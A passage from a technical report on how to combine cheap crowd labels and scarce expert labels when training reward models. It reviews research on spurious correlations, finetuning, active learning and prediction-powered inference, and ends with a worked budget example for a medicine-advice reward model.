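| No yellow squares | Bias persists | Bias persists but is weaker |
| Squares placed at random | Some bias persists | Bias disappears |

Wang and Russakovsky trained all the layers on photographs of both men and women, which corresponds to the case where the bias disappears, so the two papers are compatible. For a reward model that has learned to favour length, the counterexamples would be expert pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

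In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) measured how badly finetuning can fail without counterexamples. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images, 60% of which had a small box whose position revealed the correct category, and then finetuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. The table shows the percentage of test images on which the network gave the expected answer. For the last column, they kept the box but replaced the picture, and the expected answer is the category that the box indicates.

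| Second stage | No box | Box in a random position | Box kept, picture replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train all layers, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Retrain only the last layer | 71.6 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| The researchers' own method | 74.1 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

After ordinary finetuning, the network did well on images without boxes, but when the box and the picture disagreed, it still followed the box 83% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A developer who tested only on images without boxes would have missed the problem. This resembles the linear example, where training on equally long answers left the length weight unchanged.

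A large learning rate did break the reliance on the box, but Lubana and colleagues warn that it probably also distorts the useful features, so that finetuning needs about as many examples as training from scratch. Their method pushes the network's weights away from the old solution and makes its internal representations of images with and without boxes more alike. It requires images that contain the box, so it works only for a cue the developer has identified.

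### Retraining only the readout

A biased network may still have the features it needs. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this with pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In the training data, the background matched the bird 95% of the time. The trained network was 98.1% accurate on average but only 74.9% on its worst combination of bird and background.

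The researchers then discarded the last layer and fitted a new one on a small set with equal numbers of all four combinations, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They did the same for three other tasks: recognising blond hair, where gender was the misleading cue; deciding how two sentences relate, where words such as "no" and "never" suggested a contradiction; and detecting toxic comments, where the cue was the mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The results were:

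| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell in every task because the misleading cue had predicted the correct label for most examples, so a developer who judged the repair by average accuracy would have rejected it.

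In a more extreme version of the bird task, the training set contained no birds on the wrong background. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but it rose to 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its readout gave too much weight to the background.

That network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it probably had useful bird features from the start. Networks that start from random weights can fail to learn the harder feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained some on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. A new readout could not recover the vehicle well if the digit had always predicted it in training, but could if the digit had been wrong in just 1% of the training images. If this holds for preference data, a few crowd labels that go against the usual preference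 for long answers may be enough to keep a better feature available.

Training a new readout requires counterexamples as much as full finetuning does, which is probably why it failed for Lubana and colleagues. It also left some bias when Salman and colleagues placed yellow squares at random. The frozen features in that experiment came from a different dataset and may have mixed information about the square and the objects in a way that no linear readout could separate. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to misleading cues.

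### Correcting a trained reward model

More recently, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied a second stage of counterexamples to reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness), then compared how reward models and people chose between each rewritten response and a plainer version. The models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

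Some of these biases seem to come from the preference labels. When only one of two responses in the training data used a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it just 54.4% of the time, yet the trained models strongly favoured jargon, so a slight preference in the labels can apparently become a strong one in the model.

To correct this, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and finetuned the reward models on the results. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not overrated lists or flattery to begin with, so training on pairs in which the response with the feature always lost made them underrate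 both. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

This experiment comes closest to correcting a crowd-trained reward model, and the correction partly worked. The WorldPM models also came to rely less on style as training continued, without any expert labels. But Bharadwaj and colleagues took their human judgments on four of the five features from online crowdworkers, so their results show that a second stage can bring a reward model closer to laypeople's judgments, not that it can replace laypeople's mistakes with expert knowledge. The method also works only on biases the developer has already identified, so a developer who doesn't know about ACE inhibitors can't write counterexamples about them.

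### Damage from the first stages of training

Poor early training can do lasting harm to networks that start from random weights. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained an image classifier on blurred pictures, then switched to sharp ones for 160 more passes over the data. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times as high as without blur. Forty passes of blur later in training did little or no harm.

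The network recovered fully after early training on upside-down pictures or on labels with the category names swapped. Replacing the pictures with pure noise did less damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that this is because the network learns nothing about real images from noise, but learns from blurred pictures that real images contain no fine detail.

When crowd workers judge answers by length, their labels are more like blurred images than swapped names, because they reward a model for ignoring the medical content. A network trained with the names "cat" and "dog" swapped still has to tell the animals apart, so it learns the right features. Crowd labels resemble swapped names only in that the text is intact and the verdicts are wrong.

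Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested something closer to bad labels followed by good ones. They trained image classifiers for 700 passes on flawed data, with either wrong labels or too few images, and then for 800 passes on the full, correct data. They measured how useful the early features were by fitting a new readout to them with correct labels. Early features that gave about 30% accuracy on this test hardly affected the final network, but those that gave about 60% markedly lowered its accuracy.

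Their explanation is that a network tends to reuse old features that are good enough instead of learning better ones. Nearly useless features don't cause this problem, because the network has to replace them. This would be a problem for crowd labels, which are usually good enough to be worth learning from. In a related experiment, the network's accuracy on its own training images was almost unaffected, but its accuracy on new images fell. Training a fresh network to copy its answers on the training images restored the lost accuracy. A developer could try the same repair on a reward model by training a new copy of the original language model on the staged model's verdicts after the expert stage, but the copy would also learn any wrong verdicts that the staged model still gives.

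An early stage can do harm even when all its labels are correct. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on half of an image dataset and then on all of it, and compared them with networks trained on all of it from random weights. The accuracy of an 18-layer network and of logistic regression, which has only one layer, was as follows:

| Dataset, model and optimiser | Fresh start | Started on half the data |
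|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers, gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression, gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |

Logistic regression was barely affected, as expected of a model whose loss has a single minimum. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found lasting effects of early training in networks with several layers, all linear, so having multiple layers may be enough to cause these effects.

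Only a few passes over the first half of the data were enough to cause damage in the 18-layer network. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size avoided it, but training then took about as long as starting fresh, and the final weights had little relation to the weights from the first stage. Ash and Adams found a simpler remedy, which is to set each weight to

new weight = λ × old weight + small random noise, with λ between 0 and 1,

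before the second stage. This closed most of the gap while keeping much of the saving in time. The remedy would be risky for a reward model, because shrinking the weights could also damage what the language model learned in pretraining.

None of these results applies directly to reward models. The image networks started from random weights and usually trained for hundreds of passes, whereas a reward model starts with features from pretraining and typically trains for only one pass over its crowd labels. Ash and Adams also say their finding is consistent with the known benefits of pretraining when the later dataset is small. A developer with a few thousand expert labels is in that situation.

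Recent experiments with language models show that early training affects how well they learn later. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares nine versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, each pretrained with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay, then finetuned on six sets of reasoning problems. Weight decay shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step. At each learning rate, stronger weight decay gave better results after finetuning, and the version that did best in pretraining was not always the best afterwards.

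*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes models with 5 to 27 million parameters that were trained on a repeating cycle of languages. After enough languages, they learned Vietnamese more slowly. The crowd-then-expert plan switches sources only once, so this gradual loss matters more for developers who retrain the same reward model on many successive batches of labels.

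### Using feedback from the start

If later correction is unreliable, a developer might use the better feedback from the beginning. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried this with small language models trained on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each sentence for problems such as toxicity or personal data, and the researchers used the score to tag the sentence "good" or "bad" at its start. They trained the models on all the text, then gave them the "good" tag at test time. Anthropic's preference pretraining used similar tags.

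The average toxicity score of the model's text was 0.0141 without feedback and 0.0011 with tags throughout training. For personal data, the researchers also tried adding feedback later. The model with tags throughout produced about 1.3 pieces of personal data per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 for a model that received feedback only in the second half of training and 2.3 for one that received it only in the last tenth. An automated search for prompts that bring out personal data took ten rounds to make the tagged model do as badly as a finetuned model did after one.

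These figures suggest that preventing a habit works better than training it away later, but they don't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of feedback. The model trained with tags throughout received twice as much feedback as the one that started halfway, and ten times as much as the one that started near the end. Korbak and colleagues link the result to the quantity of feedback. An automatic scorer can rate billions of tokens cheaply, but pharmacists can't. A developer with a fixed number of expert labels would therefore need a comparison in which each model receives the same labels at a different point in training.

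*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers better evidence on timing. The researchers mixed some of the data intended for a later training stage into the pretraining of models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. This often made little or no difference to performance right after the later stage, but when the researchers then finetuned the models on something else, those with early exposure kept more of what they had learned. Similarly, two reward models could repeat the crowd's mistakes equally often after training on crowd labels and still differ in how easily expert labels correct them.

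### How the three claims about lock-in stand

There is little evidence that crowd labels destroy or block the features a reward model needs when pretraining has already taught the model those features. The bird classifier kept its features even when the background perfectly predicted the label, and in the weak-to-strong experiments, training on weak labels made correct answers easier to recover with a new readout. The exceptions were networks that started from random weights. Specialist knowledge could still be more fragile than the common features in these tests. None of the experiments probed a reward model for specialist knowledge, such as drug interactions, before and after it was trained on laypeople's labels.

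The evidence is much stronger that the model represents the feature but doesn't use it properly in its score. This happened with birds, faces and sentences, and reward models' preference for jargon and vagueness may be another case. Whether this kind of bias persists depends heavily on the later data. Expert labels, however accurate, can leave it in place if they never cover examples where the misleading cue points to the wrong answer. A modest number of such examples can remove much of the bias.

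The evidence conflicts on whether a first stage increases the number of expert labels a model needs. Warm starts and half-useful features lowered final accuracy in image networks, and Anthropic's scrambled symbols slowed later learning. But in the experiments by Mallen and Belrose, weak labels greatly reduced the number of correct labels needed when the budget was small. These findings are consistent if a first stage helps when good labels are scarce and hurts when they are plentiful. A developer with plenty of expert labels could then skip the crowd stage, so the harm would matter most at intermediate budgets. Nobody knows whether real crowd errors, which may be especially easy for a language model to learn, would make the harm start at much smaller budgets.

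### The missing experiment

To settle this, researchers would have to train a reward model on real crowd labels and then on real expert labels, and compare it with one trained only on expert labels and one trained on both kinds mixed together. The subject should be one where laypeople often miss the main fault in a response, such as advice about medicines. The researchers would randomly divide one pool of response pairs between laypeople and pharmacists, so that the two sets of labels differ only in who gave them. They might collect 40,000 crowd labels and 4,000 expert labels, and give the pharmacists enough time to check each answer.

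All three reward models would start from the same language model. The researchers would train each with 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 expert labels, and repeat every run with several random seeds. They would tune the learning rate separately for each model and budget, and tune the weight of the expert labels in the mixed model. They should count the labels used for tuning towards the expert budget, as Mallen and Belrose did.

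The gold set needs many contested pairs, on which laypeople agree on one answer and pharmacists agree on the other. With 1,000 such pairs, the margin of error on a model's accuracy would be about 3 percentage points. Only about 265 of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs were contested, so finding 1,000 among general requests would require nearly 40,000 pairs, each labelled by two laypeople and two experts. The rate should be higher among requests about medicines. A second group of pharmacists should then relabel the contested pairs, because some will be contested only by chance.

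One more comparison would show whether the crowd's particular mistakes matter. Pharmacists would also label 4,000 of the crowd's pairs, and the researchers would flip some of these labels at random until they were only as accurate as the crowd's. One model would train first on the crowd labels and another on the partly flipped labels, and both would then train on the same expert labels. If both end up worse than the expert-only model, an early stage is harmful in itself, as in the experiments by Ash and Adams. If only the crowd-trained model does worse, the cause is the crowd's systematic error.

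For each budget, the researchers would report accuracy separately for contested and ordinary pairs. If the staged model does worse than the expert-only model on contested pairs, fitting a new readout and a probe for drug interactions would help show whether training on crowd labels removed the needed features or only left them unused.

Researchers could run a small version now with MultiPref, using crowd labels on half of the uncontested pairs and expert labels on the other half. With only 265 contested pairs for testing, the margin of error would be about 6 points, so this version could detect only a large effect.

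## How to spend a limited expert budget

A pharmacist who spends five minutes on each pair of answers can label 12 pairs an hour. The developer can put those labels in a gold set, train on them, or compare them with the crowd's labels to find out where the crowd goes wrong. The pharmacist could instead spend the hour writing rules for other people or an AI model to apply.

### What an hour of expert time can buy

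The developer needs a gold set to tell whether a crowd stage helped, although the set doesn't improve the reward model. The first few hundred labels reduce the margin of error most. If accuracy is about 80%, the margin is 8 points with 100 random pairs, 4 points with 400 and 2 points with 1,600. The developer can stop adding labels when the margin is smaller than any difference that would change a decision.

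Expert labels on random training pairs mostly match the crowd's. At MultiPref's reversal rate of 9.2%, an expert would contradict the crowd about once an hour. Experts disagree with the crowd more often on well-chosen pairs, but their labels on those pairs can't double as a gold set, because the crowd's error rate there is much higher than on the rest.

Checking a crowd label takes about as long as labelling the pair from scratch, since the pharmacist has to read both answers either way. Hiding the crowd's label is better because the pharmacist then isn't tempted to defer to it. The same five minutes then produce both a training label and a check on the crowd's label.

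### Rules for choosing pairs

*Model uncertainty.* The developer trains a reward model on crowd labels, scores both answers in every remaining pair, and converts each gap in scores into a probability. Experts label the pairs with probabilities closest to 0.5, and training continues on their labels. Mallen and Belrose got a small gain from this rule at a budget of 257, but not at their other budgets. The experts also can't start labeling until the first stage of training has finished.

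If training on crowd labels leads the model to score the potassium advice 4 points above the other answer, the model assigns it a 0.98 probability of being better. The pair then goes to the back of the queue, behind thousands of pairs with probabilities closer to 0.5. This rule can't distinguish a mistake that the crowd makes consistently from a correct prediction made with high confidence.

*Crowd disagreement.* Several crowd workers label each pair, and experts label the pairs on which the workers disagree. If 90% of laypeople prefer the dangerous potassium advice, three of them will disagree only 27% of the time. If laypeople are evenly divided on a harmless pair, perhaps because only one answer has headings, three will disagree 75% of the time. The pharmacist is then almost three times as likely to see the harmless pair as the dangerous one. Under this rule, experts would have seen none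 of the roughly 265 MultiPref pairs on which the crowd unanimously contradicted them.

Experts can label pairs chosen to counter a suspected bias. The developer first names a cue that the crowd may be overrating, such as length, then finds pairs in which the shorter answer may well be right, or makes some by padding a wrong answer. Experts label them without knowing which answer the developer expects to win. The set should also include pairs whose longer answer is right, or the model may learn to penalize length, much as the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected came to underrate lists and flattery.

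The third rule can find the crowd's confident mistakes, but only the kinds that somebody already suspects. Having experts check a random sample of pairs can reveal other kinds. If the crowd is confidently wrong on 2% of pairs, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of these mistakes, and a pharmacist may notice that several involve blood-pressure drugs. If the experts find no confident mistakes in the 300 pairs, the true rate is probably below 1%.

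### Predicting where the crowd is wrong

A developer can also train a separate model to predict when the crowd and the experts will differ. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) analyses a learner that can request labels from either a cheap labeller, such as a medical resident, or an expensive one, such as a physician. The goal is to match the physician's labels nearly as well as possible while requesting few of them.

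Their algorithm starts with some expert labels and then works in rounds, halving the target error each time:

1. Keep every classifier that fits the labels so far about equally well. Where they all give the same answer, accept it and ask nobody.
2. Draw a sample of the examples on which they disagree, and get both the cheap and the expert label for each.
3. Use this sample to train a *difference classifier*, which predicts whether the two labellers will disagree.
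4. For other disputed examples, ask the expert if the difference classifier predicts a disagreement, and the cheap labeller if it doesn't.

A false alarm from the difference classifier wastes one expert label, but a missed difference puts a wrong label into the training data. The misses follow a pattern, so more data won't average them out. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore cap the rate of missed differences and, within that limit, ask the expert as few questions as possible.

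For example, imagine 10,000 pairs on which a pharmacist would reverse the crowd 600 times. An ordinary classifier might flag 300 pairs for review, catching 240 reversals and leaving 360 wrong labels in the data. A cautious one might flag 2,500 pairs, catching 590 reversals and leaving only 10 wrong labels. The cautious classifier makes more than four times as many mistakes, counting unnecessary flags, but the pharmacist still doesn't have to review 7,500 of the pairs.

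Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that, with high probability, the final classifier's error on the expert's labels is within a chosen amount ε of the best achievable, even though many of its training labels came from the cheap labeller. This requires a difference classifier that rarely misses a disagreement between the two labellers. A difference classifier that sent every example to the expert would meet this requirement, so the guarantee doesn't ensure any savings in expert labels. Those savings depend on how often the two labellers agree on the disputed examples, and on whether the difference classifier can recognise those cases. In the worst case, the algorithm needs about as many expert labels as it would without the cheap labeller.

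When even the best classifier makes some errors, halving ε roughly quadruples the number of expert labels needed for the main task but only doubles the number needed for the difference classifier. However, the constants in the proof are so large that, with half of the examples in dispute and a target of 5 points, the formula requires more than ten million double-labelled examples. The paper is therefore useful for designing such a system, but not for deciding how many labels to buy.

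The method suits systematic errors, because features of the pair predict them. Random errors such as misclicks are unpredictable, so a difference classifier that is allowed to miss very few errors would have to send almost every pair to the expert. Zhang and Chaudhuri acknowledge this weakness. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) presents an algorithm that doesn't need a good difference classifier and can handle randomly corrupted labels.

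A developer who applies this to reward models should still start with expert labels. If the first classifiers are trained only on crowd labels, they will all agree on the potassium advice, and it will pass step 1 without human review.

### Correcting an estimate with a small expert sample

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a different use of double-labelled pairs in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The method calculates a statistic from many cheap labels, measures on a small expert sample how far the cheap labels are off, and subtracts the error:

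estimate = cheap average on the large set + (expert average − cheap average on the small sample).

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a reward model prefers the answer a pharmacist would choose. The model agrees with the crowd on 85% of 10,000 held-out pairs. Pharmacists label a random 400 of these pairs. On that sample, the model agrees with the crowd 86% of the time and with the pharmacists 76% of the time. The crowd labels overstate accuracy by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 85 − 10 = 75%.

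As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, the confidence interval remains valid however bad the cheap labels are. But bad labels don't make it narrower. If the crowd and the pharmacists differ on 20% of pairs in this example, the corrected estimate is about as uncertain as the plain 76% from the expert sample. *PPI++* (2023) improves on this by multiplying both averages of the cheap labels by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. Here the best weight is about 0.5, and the estimate with 400 expert labels is as precise as one from about 475 expert labels alone. If the two groups differed on only 5% of pairs, it could be as precise as one from more than 1,100. The method therefore saves the most expert time when the cheap labels are good.

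It can also estimate regression weights, so a developer could use it to find out how strongly pharmacists reward length. The expert sample has to be random and must not overlap with the training data. A reward model trained on those 400 labels would agree with the pharmacists unusually often on those pairs, making the estimate too high and the interval too narrow.

If there are too few expert labels to divide between training and testing, the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses all of them for both. The developer trains several models, leaving a different part of the labels out of each, and uses the omitted part to correct that model's predictions. This gives more precise results than setting some labels aside, but requires several training runs.

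None of these methods changes the reward model. The developer learns that the model is 10 points less accurate than it appeared from the crowd labels, but it still scores the potassium advice higher.

### Human checking at scale

*Skywork-Reward-V2* pooled 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after curation. Its best model trained only on the curated pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters.

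People took part in the first stage, which had eight rounds. In each round, the developers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on human-verified ones to decide which pairs to label next. For every verified pair the model got wrong, they fetched the eight most similar pairs from a pool with unverified labels. For a pair it got right with probability p, they fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9. A group of language models then relabelled the fetched pairs, with similar human-verified examples in the prompt.

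Unlike uncertainty sampling, this method starts from mistakes that people have confirmed. One verified pair about potassium could be used to find eight similar ones, even if the reward model was confident about them. But the method can find a type of mistake only if the verified set already contains an example of it.

The second stage, which needed no people, used two reward models to decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. One was the first reward model, and the other was a new one that the developers trained only on verified pairs. When people checked random samples, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals. When two older reward models did the filtering instead, people agreed with 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the reversals.

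The developers also tested what each part contributed. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data gave almost no improvement. The other tests covered a single round and measured the change in the average benchmark score:

| Test | Method | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Who curates | AI models alone | 0.1 |
| | People | 2.3 |
| How people judge | From the conversation and answers alone | 0.4 |
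| | With AI-written notes and guidelines | 1.1 |
| | With search engines, AI assistants and a full protocol | 3.2 |

Giving the AI models similar human-verified examples improved their curation by 0.9 points. Over the eight rounds, filtering with human guidance raised the score to 79.0, compared with 74.2 for AI filtering alone. Adding the rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the human-guided score to 83.0 but barely changed the AI-only score.

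In the test of how people judge, each method had its own set of pairs, and models trained on those sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The increase from 0.4 to 1.1 could therefore be mostly due to the pairs, but the increase from 1.1 to 3.2 is too large for them to explain most of it.

These results show the value of careful checking rather than expertise. The annotators were fewer than 20 trained staff, including some of the paper's authors, who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. At 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for nine months, they would have labelled about 100,000. They also discarded pairs they couldn't decide on, which may have removed many of those that most needed an expert.

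An appendix works through a budget of $50,000, with verified pairs at $0.50, AI-labelled pairs at $0.05 and automatically filtered pairs at $0.01. The target is about 290,000 curated pairs, the number at which the 8-billion-parameter model overtook the earlier 70-billion one. Verifying 100,000 pairs would use the whole budget. The suggested split is 50,000 verified pairs, 500,000 AI-labelled pairs and several million filtered ones, but the first two items alone cost $50,000. The budget would cover 50,000 verified, 300,000 AI-labelled and one million filtered pairs. At a pharmacist's rate of, say, $6.70 per label, the verified pairs alone would cost $335,000, so a developer who needs experts has to verify far fewer pairs.

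### Does 6% of the human labels suffice?

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports matching full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human labels. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then rank the pairs by how strongly the model agrees with GPT-4o. They trust the labels at the top, reverse those at the very bottom, and have people label pairs from the low end of the ranking. They leave out many of the doubtful pairs, count each human label four times, retrain the model and repeat.

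On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with 6% of the human labels, or about 9,700. On OpenAI's summary comparisons, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% of the labels, or about 6,500.

However, Xu and colleagues altered the "human" labels before the experiments, according to an appendix. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from its prediction, 25% in the first dataset and 20% in the second. They used the altered labels as the correct answers throughout. Producing the 6% therefore required human annotation of the full datasets, so a developer starting with no labels couldn't get the same labels by annotating only 6%. The alteration also made the task easier, because it removed the labels that are hardest for a reward model to learn.

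Xu and colleagues argue that many of the original labels were wrong. Policies trained on the altered labels did better, with win rates of 55.7% against 51.0% on the first dataset and 60.2% against 59.4% on the second. That is a reasonable case for cleaning the data, but it doesn't fix the problem with the 6% figure.

The comparison with randomly chosen pairs is more useful, since both methods had the same altered labels. The policy's win rate was 58.1% with selected pairs and 52.5% with random ones on the first dataset, and 62.3% against 59.8% on the second. But selection wasn't the only cause of the improvement. When the researchers kept the selection but stopped giving human labels extra weight and leaving out doubtful pairs, accuracy on the first dataset rose from 75.0% to only 75.8% after five rounds, compared with 87.7% when they kept both steps. A few good labels added to many cheap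 ones achieve little unless the developer also gives the good ones more weight or removes some of the cheap ones.

Like uncertainty sampling, the method also misses consistent errors. If GPT-4o keeps making the same mistake, the reward model learns it and its scores agree strongly with the wrong labels, so those labels rank at the top, where nobody checks them.

### Rules that others can apply

Instead of labelling pairs, a pharmacist could write a rule such as "If the patient takes a drug that raises potassium, reject any answer that recommends a potassium-based salt substitute." Other people or an AI model could then apply the rule to thousands of pairs.

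AI models seem to make better use of detailed criteria than crowds do, as Kumar and colleagues found for emotional support. But written criteria don't settle disagreements among experts. In the experiment by Jafari and colleagues, psychiatrists who shared a rubric still disagreed. The developer should therefore have a second expert apply a rubric to a few dozen pairs before giving it to anyone else.

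In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, language models wrote a separate guideline for each pair. People rated these guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average, but the gain from using them was small enough to be uncertain. The paper also reports benchmark results for LMUnit, a family of models that check answers against written criteria. The best LMUnit model scored 82.1 on RewardBench 2, the highest score among the earlier models, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 84.1 without a rubric.

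None of these experiments compared an hour of writing rules with an hour of labelling. A developer could run that comparison for under $2,000 in expert fees, at $80 an hour. Ten hours would produce 120 labels, and another ten would produce a rubric that an AI model can apply to several thousand pairs. The developer could then train a reward model on each set of labels and compare the two on the gold set. It makes sense to label some random pairs first, because experts can only write rules about mistakes they have seen or can imagine.

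### What a pilot run can settle

Two studies of how to divide an annotation budget suggest that small trials are worthwhile, although both concern demonstrations (example answers for a model to imitate) and preference pairs, not crowd and expert labels. A bad split can waste most of the money. In *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025), 5,000 examples with a quarter spent on demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters spent on them, for summaries, helpfulness and school mathematics.

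Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, asked whether a good split of the annotation budget between SFT and RL for a small model is also good for a large one. On most tasks, 55% to 75% of the possible range of splits came within 10% of the best result. The acceptable range for a small model usually also worked for larger ones, up to 14 billion parameters.

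They recommend testing five splits on the smallest model in a family, choosing a tolerance of 5% to 10%, and taking the midpoint of the acceptable range. In their runs, the chosen split met a 5% tolerance on the larger model in 94.3% of cases and a 10% tolerance in 97.1%.

The two papers are easier to reconcile if we distinguish performance from money. When returns are diminishing, the last few percent of performance can require several times as many labels, so a split that is near-optimal by the second paper's standard can still waste money. If a reward model's best accuracy is 80%, for example, 76% would be near-optimal under a 5% tolerance.

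The procedure also saves computing time but not labels, because the small model trains on the full budget of examples. When expert labels are the main expense, a pilot has to use fewer of them, and the best split may change as the number grows. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, the best split moved from all weak labels to all correct ones. Running the pilot at two sizes, such as 100 and 400 expert labels, would show how the best split is changing. Wang, Verma and colleagues left budgets below 5,000 examples out of their main analysis because the results were noisy, so a pilot of this size needs several random seeds.

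### A budget of $20,100

A hypothetical developer wants a reward model for questions about medicines. A crowd label costs $0.67, the price Raghavendra and colleagues quote for a human preference label. The other figures in this example are invented. A pharmacist paid roughly $80 an hour takes five minutes to label a pair, so an expert label costs about $6.70. The budget would buy 30,000 crowd labels or 3,000 expert ones. Crowd labels are right 75% of the time and expert labels 95%. One answer in each pair is longer, and the longer answer is correct in three quarters of the pairs.

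The gold set costs $4,020, which pays for 600 expert labels. One pharmacist labels 470 random pairs and will prefer the shorter answer in about 130 of them. About 18 of those labels will be wrong, so a second pharmacist labels the 130 pairs again. That leaves roughly 110 pairs in which the shorter answer really is better, enough to measure accuracy on them to within about 9 percentage points.

**Pilot, $5,360.** The crowd labels 4,000 other pairs, and pharmacists label a random 400 of the same pairs. The two groups will disagree on about 110 of the 400, whether the crowd's errors are random or systematic. To tell which, the developer has to sort the disagreements by length:

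| Pharmacist's choice | Pairs | Crowd disagrees if its errors are random | Crowd disagrees if it always picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer | 110 | 35 | 110 |
| Longer answer | 290 | 75 | 0 |

The developer then trains four reward models, each on $2,680 worth of these labels. The next table shows the expected results. For random errors, it gives the equivalent number of error-free labels, using the (1 − 2ε)² rule for close pairs. For systematic errors, it gives the score gap on pairs whose shorter answer is correct, where a negative gap means that the model scores the wrong answer higher. The gaps come from a linear reward model with two features, correctness and length, and the two answers in each pair differ by one unit of each. The model's weights start at zero, and it is trained for one pass over the data with a learning rate of 0.01.

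| Training labels | Random errors: equivalent clean labels | Systematic errors: score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 crowd | 1,000 | −2.9 |
| 400 expert | 324 | +0.7 |
| 2,000 crowd, then 200 expert | up to 662 | −1.4 |
| The same 2,200, mixed | up to 662 | −1.8 |

If the crowd's errors are random, crowd labels alone are the best use of the budget and expert labels alone are the worst. If the crowd always picks the longer answer, the order reverses, and only the expert-trained model correctly judges pairs where the shorter answer is better.

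The staged result depends on the learning rate. Making the rate five times higher in the expert stage raises the gap from −1.4 to +0.6, so the pilot should try several rates. The mixed model instead needs each expert label to count at least 12 times before the correct answer scores higher.

If labeling errors are random, the developer should spend the remaining $10,720 on 16,000 more crowd labels, which are worth about 4,000 clean labels. The same money would buy 1,600 expert labels, worth about 1,300 clean ones.

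If the crowd's errors are systematic, more crowd labels would only strengthen the model's preference for length, so the money should go to pharmacists. If the developer continues training the model already trained on all 4,000 crowd labels, at the original learning rate, the model needs expert labels on about 210 pairs whose shorter answer is correct before it starts to rank such pairs properly. The pilot has already supplied 100. Finding the other 110 at random would take about 440 expert labels, which would cost $2,950. If the developer can select pairs so that the shorter answer is correct half the time, 220 labels would be enough, at a cost of $1,470.

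That leaves enough money to go well beyond the break-even point. The developer might use 1,200 of the 1,600 labels on selected pairs and the other 400 on random pairs, in case the crowd has other biases. An unsuspected error that affects 2% of pairs would appear in about eight of those 400.

The developer may still do better to discard the crowd-trained model and start again from the original language model with all 2,000 expert labels. That works well in this simple example because the crowd labels teach the model only to prefer longer answers. Real crowd labels also contain information about relevance and clarity, so the developer should train both versions and compare them on the gold set, scoring pairs whose shorter answer is correct separately from the rest.

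Real crowds will fall between the two cases. If the crowd disagreed with the pharmacist on 70 of the 110 pairs where the pharmacist chose the shorter answer, and on 40 of the other 290, the next step would be to read those 70. If most of them concern drug interactions, pharmacists should label the questions about interactions, and the crowd can keep labeling the rest.
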